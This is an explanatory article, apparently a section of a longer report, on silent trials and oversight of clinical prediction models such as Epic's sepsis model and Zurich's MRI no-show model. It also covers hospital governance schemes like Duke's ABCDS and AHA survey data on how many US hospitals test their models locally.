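A silent trial can also show how much work a model would create. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently from March to August 2024, before considering whether to use it. The model had been trained on data from the group's own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 hospital visits at nine hospitals.

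The results depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the usual definition in research and the one the model was trained on. SEP-1 is the basis for US hospital quality reporting, and public health agencies use the Adult Sepsis Event definition to track cases.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged visits that had sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
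| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The team needs to settle the definition before the trial starts, because a hospital that had already seen these results could choose the definition that suited its case.

Mass General Brigham tested a sepsis model across nine hospitals without interrupting nurses. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model flagged 21.2% of visits, or about 250 a day, of which about 29 involved sepsis. At 10 minutes each, checking the flagged visits would take about 42 hours of staff time a day.

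Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model only flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. They found no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent skill may therefore come from doctors' suspicions. The paper does not report whether the hospitals went on to use the model.

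### What a silent trial cannot show

University Hospital Zurich ran a 13-month silent trial of a model that predicts which outpatients will miss an MRI appointment. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) report in *From prediction to practice* that the model's AUROC was 0.65 on stored data and 0.61 in the trial, which covered 5,882 appointments. Part of the decline came from a change in record-keeping. Appointments with no recorded reason had been among the most likely to be missed, but their share of all appointments fell from about 14% before 2020 to about 5% by 2023. Clinicians don't see the scores in a silent trial, so it can't show whether they would act on them or whether acting would help.

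The silent trial was also a rehearsal, in which predictions went through every step up to the scheduling staff. For the next nine months, a member of staff phoned some of the high-risk patients to remind them of their appointments, and the others served as a control group. Patients chosen for calls missed 21.9% of them, compared with 22.0% in the control group.

Only 158 of the 274 patients answered the phone. Those who answered missed 18.4% of their appointments and those who didn't missed 26.7%, but people who answer their phone may be more likely to attend anyway. The study was also too small to rule out a reduction in missed appointments of a few percentage points. The silent trial had correctly shown that the model could pick out patients at higher risk of not attending, but it couldn't show how many of them would answer the phone or whether a reminder would change their plans.

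To find out whether a model improves care, a hospital has to compare patients treated with and without it, ideally assigned at random, as *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) recommends. The same article warns that a model's alerts can change the outcomes used to judge it. If a nurse acts on a sepsis alert and prevents the sepsis, the alert will look false in the record. A successful model can therefore look less accurate after launch, and the silent trial may be the hospital's last chance to measure its accuracy before alerts affect the outcomes.

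Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, 2026) looked more broadly at what happens to clinical AI after development, but found only 18 studies that met their criteria. They say there is no agreement on what a silent trial should include, and that evidence from live use comes mostly from rich countries and leans towards radiology. Published accounts of a hospital dropping a model after a silent trial seem to be rare, perhaps because few models fail badly enough or because teams have little reason to write papers about projects they abandon.

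### Which checks can stop a deployment

Someone needs the authority to act on the results of a silent trial. At Duke, a committee called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight has this authority. It reviews, approves and manages models from development through to everyday use, and was overseeing 52 algorithms in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

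Models pass through four phases with checkpoints between them: development, silent evaluation, a study of effectiveness in limited use, and general use. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the first as including tests on past data, and the second as a live run. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* says that every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care must be registered, including simple formulas that clinicians agreed on without machine learning. This makes it less likely that a tool will go unreviewed because staff assumed it was harmless. *AEGIS*, which proposes an automated alternative, notes that Duke relies on committee decisions and periodic human monitoring. A committee can consider things a fixed numerical rule would miss, but it may not notice a sudden fault until its next review.

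The Health AI Partnership, which advises five smaller US care providers, has published eight decision points for hospitals. They run from choosing a problem to updating or retiring an AI tool, and include gathering evidence of safety before clinical use. Hospitals are not required to follow them.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the US hospital accreditor, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, checks for risk and bias, monitoring, reporting of safety events, and staff training. The Joint Commission also announced a voluntary AI certification, which hospitals don't need in order to use AI tools. CHAI released its separate *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024) as a draft for public comment.

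DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a checklist of what researchers should report about studies of the stage after a silent trial, when a few clinicians first use the output on real patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using it to examine how easy a tool is to use, how often clinicians override it and whether they accept its output too readily, none of which a silent trial can measure.

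| Scheme | What it requires | Can it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's ABCDS Oversight | Registration, tests on past data, silent evaluation, review at each checkpoint | Yes, at Duke |
| Health AI Partnership | Nothing; it recommends eight decision points | No |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Nothing for hospitals in general; governance, monitoring and training for those seeking certification | No, though a hospital can miss out on the certificate |
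| DECIDE-AI | A full report of the first use by clinicians | No, though a journal can reject the paper |

Most hospitals depend on their own managers to reject a poor tool. Published advice on implementation covers the later stages least. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) cites a review in which 84% of implementation frameworks covered planning, 60% evaluation, 52% integration into care and 24% improvement after launch.

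### How many US hospitals test their models

In its survey, the American Hospital Association asks hospitals that use predictive AI what share of their models they have tested on their own patients. Chang and colleagues report the results.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
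| Bias, for at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, for all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Results after launch, for at least some models | Not asked | 79% |
| Results after launch, for all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

In 2024, about 3% of hospitals reported testing none of their models for accuracy, and about 5% reported testing none for bias. Another 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. If the person answering for a hospital's IT doesn't know whether anyone has checked the models, any checks probably have little influence on decisions.

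Studies that report lower figures mostly use a stricter standard. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) reports that 61% of hospitals using predictive models tested accuracy locally and 44% tested for bias. These figures are close to the 2023 shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models. In 2024, small, rural and independent hospitals tested less than others, as did hospitals without the market-leading EHR.

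Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 survey to see whether careful hospitals were slower to adopt generative AI. For each of 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models, they counted how many of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) the hospital carried out on most or all of its models.

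| Checks on most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did one or two of the three checks were more likely to be early adopters of generative AI than those that did all three. This supports the worry that some hospitals adopted it before they had good ways to test it. But hospitals that did none of the checks were the slowest to adopt it, probably because a shortage of money and staff limits both testing and adoption.

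About 80% of the most careful hospitals were using generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 79% of hospitals that carried out one check. These figures are consistent with a delay of up to a year, though testing did not necessarily cause it. Among for-profit hospitals, only 6.5% were early adopters and 51.4% planned to start within a year, which may reflect decisions by a few large chains.

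### Whether the checks are themselves a barrier

Critics of extensive checks object to the delay. Zurich's silent trial lasted 13 months and Boston's lasted more than five. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) says the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. Fully checking a one-year prediction, like that of Stanford's artery model, therefore takes at least a year.

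Hospital size also strongly affects how long it takes to collect enough cases. Statisticians often recommend testing a model on at least 100 patients who have the outcome. Mass General Brigham as a whole reached 100 sepsis cases in about three days. Its two critical access hospitals, which are small and rural, had 102 cases between them in the whole trial, so either one alone would have needed most of a year to reach 100.

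A silent trial also needs its own approvals. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) says an American ethics board can usually review one through a faster procedure, but the board must decide whether the software counts as a medical device and needs to see an assessment of bias. A small hospital may have nobody who can prepare the documents for this review.

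The delay can also harm patients. The San Diego team estimated that its sepsis alerts prevented about two deaths in every 100 cases. If that estimate were right and applied elsewhere, a hospital with 100 cases a month that ran the model silently for a year would miss the chance to prevent about 23 deaths.

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before the University of Michigan published its test. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and triggered alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. A hospital that went straight to live use to save lives would have burdened its nurses and missed most of the patients it hoped to help. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) describes the shortage of local testing as a notable gap and calls on government and industry to help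 close it.

The argument for checking first is stronger, because a hospital rarely knows beforehand whether its tool is like San Diego's or like Epic's first version. It can still limit the delay. Comparing live inputs and scores with those in the training data takes days and would have revealed the fault in Toronto's kidney model, which flagged every child. A small hospital could make this comparison with the vendor's help and use accuracy results from similar hospitals, though it would still have to set its own threshold. A full silent trial makes most sense for a model that nobody has tested elsewhere, or one whose false alarms lead to risky treatment.

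### Whether checks lead to better decisions

There is good evidence that checks find faults. The silent trial in Toronto found the file format problem, the PACS-AI audit found models with missing parts, and shadow running in Greater Manchester helped the trusts choose which X-ray findings to treat as urgent. In each case the team could correct the problem or change the settings before clinicians relied on the output.

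There is much weaker evidence that checks lead hospitals to choose better tools or drop bad ones. No study appears to have compared the decisions of hospitals that assess their tools with those of similar hospitals that don't. The history of Epic's first sepsis model suggests that a test result alone often changes little. Dutta and colleagues cite Epic's figure that 125 health organisations were still running that version in May 2025, nearly four years after the Michigan study. Some may have adjusted it or found that it worked acceptably for their patients, but probably not all of them did. El Arab and colleagues similarly found that monitoring is more useful when a hospital has already decided who will act on the results and how.

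A large hospital group could test the value of assessment by randomly assigning half of its low-risk proposals to the full process and the rest to a short review. After two years, it could compare how many tools in each half were still in use, how many had needed urgent repairs and how much staff time each half had taken.
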